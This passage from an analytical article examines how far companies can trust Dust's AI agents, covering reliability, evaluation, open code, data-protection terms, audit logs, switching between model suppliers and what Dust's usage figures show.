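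At the time, one of Dust's own agents turned a week of Slack messages about incidents into a table for the weekly meeting, and others drew the financial graphs. Polu hoped that one agent would eventually run them all, and by 2026 an agent was coordinating the whole meeting.

Harrison Chase, who runs LangChain, would put more of the script into ordinary code. In a 2025 example that AI Engineer recounts, an agent told to do one step after another might follow that order about 90% of the time, while a conventional program always would. Even in the right order, either step could still go wrong. Dust's 2024 scripts gave less assurance than Chase's code because they were in English and the model still had to follow them.

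According to Anthropic, as the models improved, Dust's agents went from four or five tool calls per run to eight or more without any engineering work by Dust, which later raised the limit from 8 to 24. For a single research task, Claude went from consulting five sources to fourteen. Polu praised the newer models for exploring related information without being told to. That is useful in research, but a company may not want it from an agent that updates customer records, where the old scripted approach still makes sense.

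In 2026 Polu still called models "jagged" because they can excel at one task and fail at a similar one. A good record on one task is therefore weak evidence about the next. An agent might log sales calls correctly for months and then misread the first contract priced in two currencies. Companies should extend trust one task at a time and check everything again when the task changes.

Reliability matters even more when nobody has asked the agent to start. The episode summary for *AI Agents Are Here* (2025), a conversation between Polu and Chase on The Generalist, names reliability as the main blocker to "ambient" agents, which work in the background, but doesn't attribute this view to either man. Dust now offers such agents. One option, described in its changelog, lets an agent reply to every message in a Slack channel without being mentioned, so a wrong answer can reach the whole channel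 before anybody has checked it.

### How a company can judge its own agents

Polu has said that it is hard to tell whether an agent works. When Latent Space asked him about testing agents that act on systems nobody can simulate, such as a company's live Salesforce account, he agreed that this was a problem and said it made even improving an agent's instructions difficult. He hoped that models could grade users' conversations with agents, but people find these extremely hard to grade too, because a user who leaves after one answer may have been satisfied or may have given up.

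He concluded that this was a product problem. Dust had to get users to give feedback so that the person who built the agent could improve it. Feedback helps find answers that annoy people, but it is a poor way to find confident mistakes because users won't report a wrong figure they believe.

Polu ranked formal evaluations below product work. He said that choosing between two versions of GPT-4 might bring a 5% improvement, while Dust could gain far more by changing the product. He also said Dust would have to do evaluations eventually because "we still want to be serious people". That priority made sense for a company of 25 people choosing between similar models, but it makes less sense for a customer deciding whether an agent can work alone.

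Dust has since started periodically benchmarking the models behind its three automatic options, Basic, Standard and Premium, and changes the lists when it prefers a different model. Its documentation also has guides to troubleshooting agents and to self-improving skills. The benchmarks help Dust choose a default for thousands of customers, but they don't measure how well one company's agent handles renewals.

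Model makers' own tests have the same limit. Dust's changelog cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.1 Sol, at low reasoning effort, has a factual-error rate of 7.7%, down from 11.4% for its predecessor. That is still short of two nines, or 99% accuracy, though OpenAI's questions are probably harder than filling in a customer record.

A company can run a better test on its own past work, without needing a simulation. It could give the agent a few hundred old cases with read-only access and compare the agent's proposed changes with what employees did. Polu learned from his research that a workflow built around one example will fit only that example, and he recommends using a dozen. A dozen is enough to improve the instructions but far too few to justify trusting the agent, because an agent that is right 90% of the time will get all twelve right in about 28% of such tests.

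### Letting customers read the code

A company that relies on Dust's agents also has to trust Dust, which keeps copies of the company's documents on its servers. Polu told Latent Space in 2024 that all of Dust's code is public, which helps when a customer's security team has questions because Dust can show them the code. He conceded that public code also helps attackers. But he doesn't believe in security through secrecy, and he thinks outside researchers who are paid for finding bugs do better work when they can read the code.

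Open code is an advantage for a customer with staff who can read it. They could check, for instance, whether Dust stops a program from automatically approving an agent's actions. They could not learn from the code which Dust employees can open customer data, or whether the servers run exactly the published version.

Any such review also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic reports that AI writes between 60% and 90% of Dust's code, depending on the engineer, up from roughly 30% in early 2025. It says Claude also reviews proposed changes. Polu told French Tech Journal that his engineers now "supervise, review and coach the models". Dust therefore has to check AI's work too, and its customers depend on how well it does so.

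### What Dust promises about customer data

Dust's *Admin guide* says that nobody trains models on customers' prompts or company data. The contract terms are in Dust's *Security Measures Schedule*. Dust hosts the data on Google Cloud, encrypts it in storage and in transit, and backs it up at least daily. Customers can have their data deleted unless a law or regulation requires Dust to keep it.

Dust separates customers by "logical segregation", which ties every piece of data to one workspace's identifier. Software enforces this separation, so a bug could show one company's files to another. A security team with only a few days to read Dust's code should probably start with the part that separates customers.

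Dust also has a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor tests whether a company's security controls worked over a period of time. Customers can get the report from Dust, and should read it for any exceptions the auditor noted. It doesn't measure how often agents are wrong. Under the schedule, each customer decides whether the security measures meet its legal obligations, and Dust can change the measures as long as overall security doesn't get worse.

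The audit log is the most useful feature for finding out what an agent did. Dust's *Audit Logs* describes a tamper-evident record of significant actions in a workspace, which separates what people did from what agents did. Only the Enterprise plan includes it. Companies can stream the log to monitoring systems such as Datadog or Splunk, where security staff can set alerts.

When an agent runs a tool, the log's main "actor" field names the person or API key that started the run, while separate metadata shows that an agent did the work. Someone who searches by actor alone could blame an employee for an agent's mistake. Companies on cheaper plans have a worse problem, because they have to reconstruct events from conversations and the records of whatever systems the agent touched. That would make it hard to justify giving unattended agents write access.

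### The freedom to change models

Polu argues that sovereignty should begin with the company, although governments discuss it in terms of countries. He told French Tech Journal that companies "should have the freedom to switch between intelligence providers", and compared this to buying machines separately from the energy that runs them. He gave MLOps Community a more practical reason, which is that nobody knows where the next best model will come from.

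Models are less interchangeable than electricity from different suppliers. Anthropic describes how Dust gives each model its own prompting and its own way of handling context. A company that switches models also loses its evidence for trusting the agent, since 3,000 correct records from the old model are weak evidence of how the new one will perform. Dust sometimes makes the switch itself, as when it automatically moved agents on two older DeepSeek models to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Anyone who had stopped checking those agents should have started again.

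A company that switches models still depends on Dust, which holds its agents' instructions, spaces and approval settings. Hubert acknowledged to Madrona that sitting between companies and model makers "requires you to be incredibly trusted".

Each supplier a company uses also receives its prompts, along with any passages the agent has retrieved from company documents. That means another contract to review and another firm that could leak the data. The terms vary by model:

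- **Grok 4.6 and 4.7** come with zero data retention, meaning the supplier doesn't keep the data after processing it. Dust withholds both from workspaces that must keep their data in the EU, and says that Grok 4.6 processes data in the US.
- **Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon** are available in Dust's EU region.
- **DeepSeek V4.1 Flash** reaches Dust through Fireworks, which runs the model. A data protection officer should therefore look at Fireworks' terms first, and only then at who developed the model.

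Having a choice of models can also improve data protection. Hubert told Sequoia Capital that some companies were considering running small models on their own devices for certain tasks and using the most capable outside models only for less sensitive data.

If a model supplier has an outage, Dust's automatic options switch to the next available model on the list, which may belong to another supplier. The model picker shows the replacement, but nobody may be looking at it when a scheduled agent runs at night. If the builder has chosen a specific model, Dust warns of the outage and doesn't switch. Agents that handle payroll or legal files should use a specific model, because a failed run is better than sending the data to a supplier the company hasn't reviewed. Dust also tells users to review completed actions before they retry a failed message, because a retry could repeat them and, for example,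 send a customer the same email twice.

### What the usage figures show

Dust's main evidence that customers trust its agents is how many people use them. In 2024 Polu told Latent Space that 60% to 70% of employees at a typical enterprise customer used Dust every week, and that at one company 88% used it daily. Anthropic now reports that weekly use averages 70% across customer organisations.

These figures are hard to reconcile with Dust's 2026 totals, which average about 17 monthly users per organisation. If 70% of everyone at those organisations used Dust every week, the organisations would average fewer than 25 people each, yet in 2024 Polu described his ideal customers as technology companies with 500 to 5,000 people. The most likely explanation is that the percentage covers only some customers, or only employees who have accounts.

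Even an accurate figure would measure adoption, not safety. People may use an agent because it is quick or because their manager expects it. Hubert told Madrona about employees who asked Dust hard questions and got unsatisfying answers. They would still count as active users, and Hubert saw the fact that they had asked Dust at all as a weak sign of success.

Hubert's most impressive customer story has a similar gap. He told Sequoia Capital about a company that was expanding into a new country and used Dust to compare businesses' websites with their incorporation documents. The project took two weeks to launch, supported three employees, and saved more than 600 hours a month. That is more than 200 hours per employee, which exceeds a full-time month, so the figure presumably includes work by people the company would otherwise have hired.

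The three employees were not yet familiar with the language of the documents, so they could see how much time the agent saved but would have had trouble noticing when it misread something. Hubert gave no error rate. A prospective customer should ask Dust for an introduction to a company that has counted its agents' mistakes, and ask whether Dust has ever had a security incident.
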